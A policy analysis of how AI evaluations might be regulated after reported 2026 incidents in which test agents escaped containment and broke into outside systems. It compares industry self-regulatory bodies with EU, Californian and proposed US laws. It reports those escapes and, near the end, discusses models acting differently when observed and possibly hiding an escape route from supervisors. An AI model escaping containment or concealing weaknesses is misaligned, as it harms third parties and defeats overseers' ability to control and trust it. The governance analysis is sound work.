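The Council on Foreign Relations article has three authors: Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA; Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST; and Kat Duffy, who works on technology policy at the Council. They think a body like FINRA could work, but raise five problems its designers need to solve.

Companies would be paying for their own evaluators, which could compromise the evaluators' independence. The paper compares this with credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated and lost much of the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. A board with a public majority helps, but public members can acquire conflicts of interest too. The paper therefore proposes funding safety definitions entirely with money from outside the industry and letting companies pay for shared testing equipment. This would be a safeguard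 against capture, though someone would have to find the money. Nuclear operators fund INPO and it has still been strict with them, so industry money is probably tolerable if the developer being checked can't choose the checker or cut its fee.

**National security.** A body that tested every leading developer's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous to publish. If intelligence agencies took it over to protect those secrets, the public would have little reason to trust it. At least for containment failures, the body could publish that an agent had escaped a test, whom it had harmed and how long the tester had taken to stop it, without explaining how the agent got out.

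**Legitimacy.** Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not accept an American body that companies pay for. This is also a practical problem because AI agents can act across borders, as the attempted hack of an Australian government website showed. In late September the EU and 21 countries asked for an international system to oversee the most capable models, according to Stan. Hassabis presents the American body as a starting point for international standards, but foreign governments would have more reason to adopt its rules if they had helped write them.

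An independent body that depends on companies' permission can evaluate only what they choose to show it. Most of the people able to test AI models well work for those companies. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) solved a similar staffing problem by borrowing employees from its members. The same arrangement would be harder in AI, because a borrowed engineer might see a competitor's unreleased model.

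Nobody has a settled method for deciding how dangerous a model is. Benchmarks become too easy, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate may not describe a system that has changed since it was tested. Containment is easier to measure. An inspector can check whether a signal gets out of a network and time how long a run continues after an alarm. A standards body could start with containment rules while researchers debate the harder ones, although a capable model may still find a way out that the inspector never tested.

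### A barrier to smaller developers

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules but objected to who would write them and in whose interest, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). 财联社 cites analysts who think the cost of compliance could become another obstacle for small laboratories, which already struggle to pay for computing power.

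The boiler and conduit cases give this charge some support, but Hassabis's proposal partly addresses it. The proposal exempts any model below the frontier thresholds, including those from startups and universities, and gives open-source developers a place on the board. A small company would face the rules only after building one of the world's most capable models, and by then it would probably have a lot of money.

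Developers of open models have a stronger objection. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker can't take it back or force them to install a fix, so a duty to deal with weaknesses after release would be much harder to meet. A rule that open models can't meet would ban them in practice. A ban might sometimes be justified, but it shouldn't be a side effect of wording that suits closed models. The body's thresholds also need watching, because the companies paying for it would have an interest in where it set them.

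The exemption doesn't suit testing accidents, though, because a small firm can run a badly contained test on someone else's powerful model. Irregular's mistake caused break-ins by models from several developers. A rule on high-risk evaluations would have to apply to the test regardless of who ran it. To keep this affordable, larger developers could share a sealed environment that small testers were free to use. The developers would benefit too, because their own models would be tested there.

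### Doubts about self-regulation

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. At a conference in Amsterdam, Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised the idea of AI companies policing themselves. Stan reported both objections four days after news of the Standards Authority broke. The companies can fairly reply that they asked for federal supervision and that the government failed to agree on it. Waiting for a law would leave testers without common rules.

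That is a good argument for starting the Authority, but it doesn't show that the Authority will restrain its founders. The three founding companies would write the rules, pay for the work and presumably decide what to do when one of them broke a rule. They also compete for the same customers. If the Authority's first serious case concerned a founder's leaky test, the other two might punish that founder to protect the industry's name, or go easy on it because they expected to need the same favour later.

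The Joint Commitment has had a friendlier reception from opponents of regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but argues that it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Even supporters of voluntary rules would need to know who picks the auditors, whether anyone outside the company reads their reports, and what happens after a failed audit. The signatories could settle all three by contract, without waiting for Congress, if they were willing to give an auditor the right to publish.

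## Public powers over AI evaluations

The proposed Standards Authority would have no government supervisor, but European and Californian laws already require large developers to manage some dangers that arise inside the company. Two government institutes also test models by agreement. Lawmakers wrote most of the existing rules with released models in mind, so it is uncertain how far they apply to the tests themselves.

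### The EU's powers since August

The EU's AI Act covers companies that provide general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate these companies, order corrective measures and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyberattacks (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

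A voluntary code of practice gives the details. Under the code, developers should assess these risks throughout a model's life and continue development only if the risks are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has not.

In October the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's break-ins. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the first requests included a question about whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of.

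Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A fine would punish a developer after a badly run test, but developers do not need the Commission's permission to start a test.

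### Does the research exemption cover a leaky test?

The companies' best defence is probably Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over internal testing. If they are right, it can regulate a chatbot after release but not a hacking test run before then.

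The exemption has limits, though. It ends once a model is on the market, so it shouldn't protect later tests of a released model. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that a company can also put an AI system into service by using it internally. But the Act's definition refers to "own use in the Union", and American developers could reply that they use and test their models mostly in the United States.

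The Commission could also argue that a developer's duty to assess risk begins before release. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Recital 97, part of the Act's commentary, supports both sides. It states that models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

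A separate exemption covers AI developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks it is narrow and suggests reading it alongside EU chemicals law, under which exempt scientific research is expected to take place "under controlled conditions". A test whose agent broke into a stranger's servers probably would not meet that description. Pistillo concedes that it is unclear how much weight to give the comparison.

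Tests in real-world conditions can also fall within the Act, according to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article about healthcare. Oddly, this rule might cover a hacking test that was deliberately given internet access more easily than one that was meant to be sealed off from the internet but wasn't.

The Commission therefore seems to have a reasonable case that its powers cover tests of released models. Its case is weaker for tests of unreleased models, and at least one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

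### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. They must normally send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

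Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI probably didn't have to report it on that ground. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

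*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that under the law, developers are meant to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies are then meant to verify the developers' claims. The report calls on California to strengthen its supply of evaluators and assessors and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also identifies the level of detail in developers' frameworks as an important early choice.

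If a developer promises to check the test environment's isolation before every run, an assessor can ask for the results of each check. But the attorney general will have trouble proving a breach if the developer promises only "appropriate" isolation. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, so for now the state relies mostly on what developers report.

### Two institutes that test by agreement

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests frontier models for dangers to national security, such as hacking and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. Britain's AISI does similar work. President Trump's June executive order also set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call.

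Neither institute can enter a developer's premises, halt its tests or make it hand over a model. They can stop only their own tests, as AISI did in July. Developers still have good reasons to cooperate, because government testers know things about weapons and foreign hackers that companies don't.

### What Congress could add

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. OpenAI supports it, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

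The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and license assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The assessor would have access to the developer's systems, staff and unredacted records. It would have to report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. This would make it harder for developers to soften a report before officials saw it, although they would still choose their own assessor.

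Somewhat smaller developers would only need an auditor to confirm that they followed their own framework, as Policy Gradients points out, and nobody would have to judge whether the framework was any good.

Under the bill, developers would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. This is a clear improvement on SB 53, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a developer could argue that an agent following a badly written prompt was never out of control. The reports would go confidentially to the Under Secretary. The reporting rules don't require anyone to tell the victim, so a company in Hugging Face's position might still not learn whose agent had attacked it.

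Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewal only on new findings. Developers could challenge an order in court. It is less clear how an order would apply to a test at an outside firm like Irregular, because the bill doesn't count lending a model to an evaluator as deployment, and the test may not count as the developer's internal use.

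Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would give officials less power. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. To block a model, it would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement.

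Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The card-security assessors are a good reason to take this prediction seriously. But Hashim also credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on containment failures than the FRONTIER Act. Lawmakers could usefully combine the containment rules in Anthropic's draft with the licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act.

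Both bills would also override state laws such as SB 53. Anthropic has called its draft's wording on this "not precise enough" and said it will revise it.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since proposed something stronger. In September he asked developers to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". His November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training. That power matters because OpenAI's models may still have been in training when they broke into Hugging Face. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

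| | Who writes the rules | Who inspects | Who could stop a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU lawmakers, with a voluntary code for the details | The Commission's AI Office | Nobody in advance, though the Commission can order corrections |
| SB 53 | Developers, on subjects the law lists | State officials, mostly from developers' reports | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce official sets minimum requirements, and developers write the rest | Licensed assessors that developers hire | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent |
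| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress and developers, since the Commerce Department could not set standards | Registered evaluators that developers may pay | A federal court, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Amodei's November plan | Congress | Outside testers, and evaluators inside companies | The government, if the test is part of risky training |

In both bills, a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. None of the known accidents of 2026 came close to that threshold, so neither bill's emergency power would have been much use against them. A power to stop leaky tests would need a far lower threshold, such as any unauthorised access to an outsider's system.

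### Who should run the tests, and who should inspect them?

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for an answer in nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in industries including aviation, telecommunications, nuclear power and finance. They divided each audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. Public bodies tended to do more of this work under four conditions:

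- The information was sensitive.
- Compliance was expensive to verify.
- The risks were uncertain.
- A failure could badly harm outsiders.

In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at every stage. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in the most safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need deep access to the model. They would leave most audits of security and company governance to private firms under public oversight. This division is hard to apply to high-risk evaluations. Checking whether a network is sealed is a security audit, which suggests a private assessor, but a public body may suit the work better because hacking transcripts are sensitive and a leak harms outsiders.

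The study also describes what governments do but doesn't measure whether it works. American regulators may be closely involved in aviation because their involvement makes flying safer, or because Congress set up the system that way long ago.

The case for public control is largely that a public inspector is independent, since it doesn't need the developer's fee or repeat business. But as the SEC's treatment of the auditors' board showed, public bodies depend on politicians for their budgets and leaders. A private assessor can also be fairly independent if someone other than the developer appoints and pays it, as in the Gujarat experiment.

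Legal access is a stronger argument for government inspection. The AI Office could insist on more documents when the first ones fell short, while METR could see only what OpenAI agreed to show it. But a law can give private assessors the same access, as the FRONTIER Act would, so governments don't have to do the inspecting themselves.

Governments also hold classified information that helps testers judge whether a model could assist with a real weapon or attack. They can share some of it with vetted private staff, but probably not all. This is a good reason for CAISI and AISI to run certain dangerous tests, but a much weaker reason for them to inspect everyone else's networks, since an inspector can find an open internet connection without classified information.

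Opponents of public control point to a shortage of experts. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for AI auditing. The AI Office had 145 staff in July, about 35 of whom worked on enforcement, and the Commission has asked for 38 more. Companies also recruit from the same small pool. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. But private assessors face this shortage too, and the skills needed to inspect containment are less rare than those needed to measure a model's abilities. A public body could also start with the few developers that run the most dangerous tests.

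Governments can be slow too. Even if the Commission opens its investigations in December, that will be about five months after the Hugging Face break-in. AISI and Anthropic changed their own practices within about three months, but fixing their own tests was easier than proving a case against somebody else. The industry's Standards Authority hasn't launched yet either.

Political pressure is harder to address. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a law other than the AI Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on US business. At home, officials with power to stop tests might favour some companies over others, the same danger as with the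 Joint Commitment. Expiry dates, published reasons and appeals to a court would reduce that danger, but they can't force a reluctant official to act.

AISI's accident is an argument against letting any tester, public or private, be the only judge of its own precautions. It is embarrassing for supporters of public control, but private testers had similar accidents, and AISI had no financial reason to play its accident down and published a detailed account.

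None of these laws and proposals deals properly with that problem. The FRONTIER Act places its duties on developers, and it excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. If CAISI ran a hacking test that leaked, the bill would apparently not require an independent inspection of CAISI. A better arrangement would let government institutes run the tests that need secret information, and give a separate body the right to inspect every high-risk evaluation, including those the institutes run.

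## What the cases share, where they differ and how far they apply to AI

The last column of this table shows the number of years from a body's first voluntary rule to the first law that made its rules, or similar ones, binding.

| Body | What prompted it | Whom a breach harms | Firms | Who checks, and who pays | Cost of a breach | Public backstop | Years to binding law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
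| IETF | Incompatible computers | Users, or strangers in the case of forged addresses | No formal members | Nobody, apart from volunteers | Lost connections, or nothing | None | None after 26 years for forged addresses |
| ASME and NFPA codes | Boiler explosions and fires | Owners and occupants | Many makers and builders | Local inspectors, from taxes and fees | A product few can sell or install | State law and the courts | Varied by state |
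| Responsible Care | Bhopal | Neighbours and workers | About 180 | The company, later an auditor it hired | Expulsion, unused in the 1990s | Separate pollution laws | Never became law |
| INPO | Three Mile Island | The public and all other operators | 27 in 2007 | Staff and peers, from members' dues | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, possible closure | NRC | Never, but federal safety rules already existed |
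| Card security | Online fraud | Banks and cardholders | Millions of merchants | An assessor the merchant hires, or the merchant | Fines and banks' claims | Three state laws and the FTC | 8, in Minnesota |
| NIH guidelines | Scientists' own warning | Laboratory staff, then the public | Hundreds of institutions | The institution's committee, at its own cost | Loss of grants | NIH as funder | Under 3 in Cambridge, never nationally |
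| NERC | A blackout and a failed bill | Customers and neighbouring utilities | More than 1,000 | Regional bodies, from a charge on customers | Fines and compulsory repairs | FERC | 37 |
| NASD, now FINRA | The 1929 crash | Investors | About 3,200 | Its own examiners, from members' fees | Fines, bans, expulsion | SEC | The law came first |
| Auditors | A Senate staff report | Investors | Five large firms and many small ones | A rival the firm paid, then the PCAOB | Very little until 2002, then fines and bans | SEC | 25 |

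The gap ranges from under three years to 37 years, and some rules never became law, so an average would be useless as a forecast for AI.

### Four patterns and the cases that fit them worst

Firms generally adopt rules that benefit them without being forced to. Browser makers offered new encryption before the IETF had approved it, and early members of Responsible Care seem to have cut accidents but not pollution. The filter that stops forged packets from entering a network fits this pattern worst. Most networks lacked it, even though it protects the operator that installs it. Similarly, OpenAI had good reason to avoid an accident as embarrassing as the Hugging Face one, but the company's technical report found that guardrails OpenAI already used on its released products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Both cases suggest that firms act on self-interest more reliably when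 someone is paying attention.

Assessors paid by the firms they assess tend to miss failures. Trustwave passed Heartland and Target, and Deloitte passed Arthur Andersen. INPO fits this pattern least well, because its evaluations are strict even though nuclear operators pay for them, but the operators can't choose their evaluators.

American chemical distributors, which store and deliver chemicals for manufacturers, had no choice of inspector either. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that their association had one outside firm inspect every member and ended the membership of nine companies that refused. By April 2000 the inspectors had made more than 120 visits and ordered only three repeats, which could mean that the distributors were careful or that the inspectors were lenient. Eighteen manufacturers paid for a separate inspection of distributors that handled especially hazardous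 chemicals. That inspection described how staff actually unloaded trucks, not just whether a written procedure existed. The manufacturers had good reason to want to hear about problems, because they had to decide whether to trust the distributor.

Binding powers usually follow a visible disaster, as they did after the 2003 blackout and the collapse of Enron. Cambridge's genetic engineering law is the clearest exception, since nobody had been hurt when it passed. A disaster isn't always enough, because after Texas's power plants froze, ten years went by without a binding federal rule. AI already fits this pattern badly, since the EU and California both passed their AI laws before the accidents of 2026.

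When government steps in, it usually supervises the private body rather than replacing it. The main exception is auditing, where the PCAOB took over from peer review. This pattern is the least reliable of the four, because a list of private bodies leaves out industries where government did the work from the start, such as aviation, which Amodei took as a model for AI.

### Who joins a voluntary programme

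In *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection* (2003), Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Lenox reports that dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members. A careless firm gains little from joining if it expects the programme to expose and expel it.

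This explanation is sensible, but four programmes can't establish it, and Lenox presents it as speculation. Expulsion may also have had another cause. Nash reports that distributors adopted their strict programme because chemical manufacturers had a contractual right to audit them, and each did so differently. One common inspection was less trouble than many different ones. The distributors' customers and suppliers mattered to them every day, whereas the public's opinion of the chemical industry mattered mostly after an accident.

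Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. In AI, frontier developers are like the manufacturers and outside testing firms are like the distributors. Shared evaluation practices will therefore probably bind testing firms like Irregular well before they bind developers like OpenAI or Google.

A programme can also survive for years without doing much good. Lenox found that large companies such as Dow and DuPont had enough at stake in the industry's reputation to keep Responsible Care going while others did nothing. The founders of the planned Standards Authority may have the same motive, so its survival would be weak evidence that it works.

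### Escalating sanctions

Several bodies in the table had a severe penalty that they could hardly use. Visa could not realistically cut off Heartland, and the chemical association never expelled anyone. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explained in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator with only one drastic sanction often can't justify using it for an ordinary offence, and firms know this. They recommended a pyramid of sanctions. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves to warnings and fines if the firm doesn't cooperate, and can eventually suspend or revoke its licence. If the firm starts to comply, the regulator goes back to persuasion.

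The severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid are meant to keep most cases at the bottom. In a later account, *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite writes that showing the ability to escalate motivates people to solve problems cooperatively. He also added a second pyramid of rewards and support to encourage leading firms to raise their standards and pull up the laggards.

Among the industry-run programmes, INPO comes closest to this pyramid of sanctions. Its own sanctions run from a private warning to suspension, and the NRC can step in if those fail. A similar sequence for AI testing might be a private warning, a compulsory reinspection, a fine, a ban on internet access during tests, and finally a ban on high-risk evaluations. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is only for catastrophes, so it would not provide the intermediate sanctions that suit most accidents.

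The theory may not work well for small testers, because escalation works on firms that expect to meet the regulator again, and a small tester might run one bad test and disappear. The evidence for the theory is also thinner than its popularity suggests. A study of 96 Australian agencies, which the book draws on, found that some had enormous powers they almost never used, but it couldn't show that those agencies got better results.

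Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed moving a whole industry up a pyramid, from self-regulation to "enforced self-regulation" and then to detailed government rules. Braithwaite had introduced the middle stage in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). At that stage, companies play a large part in setting the rules, but the state monitors and enforces them. California's SB 53 resembles this stage, but its monitoring is weak.

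### What would prove capture

Critics often allege capture whenever an industry does well out of a rule. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people diagnose it far too easily. They want anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Define the public interest in a way that evidence could contradict.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
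3. Show that the industry intended the change and took action that plausibly caused part of it.

One of their examples is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a railway lawyer. Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new federal railway commission, because it would probably come to share the railways' view. The letter shows only what one lawyer expected, though scholars have often cited it as proof of capture.

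The boiler letter passes all three tests. The code had a clear safety purpose, the answer misstated the code's requirements, and the court established who had drafted the question and why. The shrinking of the auditors' board does not pass yet, because nobody has shown that accounting firms caused it. If they did, it would be what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets a rule weakened, whereas much of the older theory concerned rules that keep competitors out.

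They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the rule or with a complete replacement, from weak capture, where the rule is still worth having. Card security is at most weak capture. The brands wrote rules that suited themselves, but customers would be no safer if shops could store card numbers however they liked.

According to the Chinese news report *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (华尔街见闻, 2026), the people being considered as scientific adviser to the planned Standards Authority include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, though the organisers have not approached everyone on the list. Her appointment would link the field's main outside reviewer to a body founded by companies that METR reviews. Critics might cite this conflict of interest, which would be worth managing but far from proof of capture. The Authority could make any later accusation easier to settle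 by recording who proposed each change to its rules and publishing every breach.

### One rule under nine kinds of enforcement

Suppose testers agreed that no test agent gets live internet access without real-time monitoring. Of the accidents in July and those at Irregular, this rule would clearly have covered only AISI's. Irregular didn't know that its tests were connected to the internet, and OpenAI thought its environment was isolated. The rule should therefore also require testers who claim to have no connection to check this before every run. It also needs a time limit for raising the alarm, since AISI's general security monitoring took three days to do so.

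OpenAI has since gone further than the rule. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, connected or not. The company found that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

The table applies the rule under each body's method of enforcement.

| Method | Who would check | When | What a breach would cost |
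|---|---|---|---|
| Published advice (IETF) | Volunteers, if anyone | After an accident | Bad publicity, if someone traces the agent |
| Code copied into law (ASME, NFPA) | A public inspector | Before the test site opens | Permission to operate |
| Self-report (early Responsible Care) | The tester | Once a year | A reminder from the trade association |
| Peer visits (INPO) | A central team with engineers from rival developers | Every two years | A poor rating, shown to rival chief executives |
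| Contract (card networks) | An assessor the tester hires | Yearly, and after a breach | The victim's costs, and perhaps the contract |
| Funding condition (NIH) | The tester's own committee | Before the test | Government grants or contracts |
| Industry standard with federal approval (NERC) | The standards body's auditors | On a schedule, and after an accident | A fine and a compulsory repair |
| Self-regulatory organisation (FINRA) | Examiners who can demand logs | More often for riskier testers | A fine, a ban for the staff responsible, or the right to run such tests |
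| Independent inspectorate (PCAOB) | Inspectors who answer to a public supervisor | Yearly, from a sample of runs | Published faults, fines and bans |

Most of these checkers would arrive long after any damage and have only the logs to read, so the tester would have to keep complete logs that neither it nor the agent could alter. The committee and the public inspector would check beforehand, so they wouldn't know whether the monitor was running during the test. An automatic switch could cut the internet connection whenever the monitor stopped. An assessor would then need to test the switch and the monitor's alarms, which is much easier than reconstructing every run.

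Self-report looks like the weakest method. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI models in use, also rates self-regulation lowest of four scenarios, because companies that set the standards can't independently verify themselves. But the paper defines self-regulation as lacking an independent certifier, so the low rating partly follows from the definition. It acknowledges that an industry group with independent auditors could do better.

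### When skipping the monitor pays

A developer that cares only about money will follow the rule if the delay costs less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. In a made-up example, setting up the monitor delays a release by two days at $3 million a day, so compliance costs the developer $6 million.

| Penalty | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
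| $1 million | 5% | $50,000 | No |
| $1 million | 100% | $1 million | No |
| $100 million | 5% | $5 million | No |
| $100 million | 10% | $10 million | Yes |

A $1 million fine, the most that SB 53 allows for each violation, would not deter this developer even if inspectors caught every breach. A $100 million fine would deter it only if the chance of detection exceeded 6%. Someone reading a random 1% of Anthropic's transcripts would have had about that chance of seeing any of its six bad runs. Inspectors can't rely on victims to identify the culprit either. Hugging Face reported its break-in to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

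Making compliance cheaper may be easier than raising fines. If developers shared a ready-made monitor that took two hours to set up, the delay would cost only $250,000. A $10 million fine with a 5% chance of detection would then be enough, since the expected penalty would be $500,000.

Large fines can also discourage developers from searching their own records, so a regulator might reduce the fine for breaches they report themselves. The reduced fine has to be lower than the expected penalty for staying silent, or the developer won't report. It also has to be higher than the cost of the delay, or the developer will skip the monitor and report the breach afterwards. With a $100 million fine and a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $10 million, and a reduced fine of $8 million meets both conditions. With a 5% chance, the expected penalty falls to $5 million, and no reduced fine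 can meet both.

The calculation leaves out conscience, as well as any damage to outsiders that the developer doesn't pay for. Braithwaite watched for-profit nursing homes agree to expensive improvements even where the regulator never prosecuted, and managers often gave the reason that it was the law. Some AI developers would surely monitor their tests for similar reasons, but they would be competing with any that didn't.

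### How far the comparison holds

Nine bodies are too few to separate causes, and almost all of them are American. Most are famous because something went wrong and a court, a journalist or an official inquiry wrote it up. Assessors who prevent failures rarely get that attention, so the record probably makes paid assessors look worse than they are. The chemical distributors' programme is much less well known than the chemical manufacturers' programme, although unlike the manufacturers' it expelled members.

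The choice of comparison also affects the conclusions researchers draw about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that researchers who draw on domestic nuclear safety rules are quite optimistic about applying them to AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives some support for that optimism, arguing that a serious AI accident could damage the reputation of the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. But it also stresses that INPO was closely linked to the industry's insurer and had the backing of federal regulators, and AI developers have neither arrangement. Researchers who started from card security or Responsible Care might well be less optimistic.

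The grid's physical security standard took nearly 19 months, while AI developers release better models every few months. This gap is a serious problem for any rule that names a benchmark or a model, but less so for a rule about network connections. A requirement to monitor a connected agent can last for years, as long as testers keep improving the monitor.

Secrecy limits what anyone can learn from AI accidents. Nobody can compare AI developers the way economists compared chemical companies, whose emissions were public. Anthropic published the number of bad runs and the total number it searched, but a developer that publishes neither may look safer simply because it has disclosed less. Secrecy also helps firms that want to misuse the rules. Pitofsky's *Self Regulation and Antitrust* warns that self-regulation can let firms damage rivals "often out of public sight", though he also thinks antitrust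 law shouldn't block legitimate programmes.

American nuclear operators and utilities could not move their plants abroad, but anyone with enough computing power can test an open model in almost any country. 华尔街见闻 reports that the Standards Authority's first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many open-model developers, though its standards could cover them later if their models become capable enough. Two of the older bodies did work across borders, with NERC's standards covering much of Canada and card brands enforcing their rules abroad through contracts with foreign banks.

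The least familiar problem is that an AI model may act differently when there are signs that it is being observed. Boilers can't do this, but people can, as when KPMG improved its paperwork after learning which audits inspectors would read. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model's outputs too often mentioned that it seemed to be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

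A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

For containment, the danger depends on the method of checking. A simple program that tries to reach an outside server gives the same result whatever the model suspects. Anthropic's practice of asking the model to look for weaknesses under supervision is more vulnerable, because a model could find a way out, not report it and use it later. Monitoring every run in the same way would remove the difference between inspection days and ordinary ones, though a capable model might still learn what the monitor misses.
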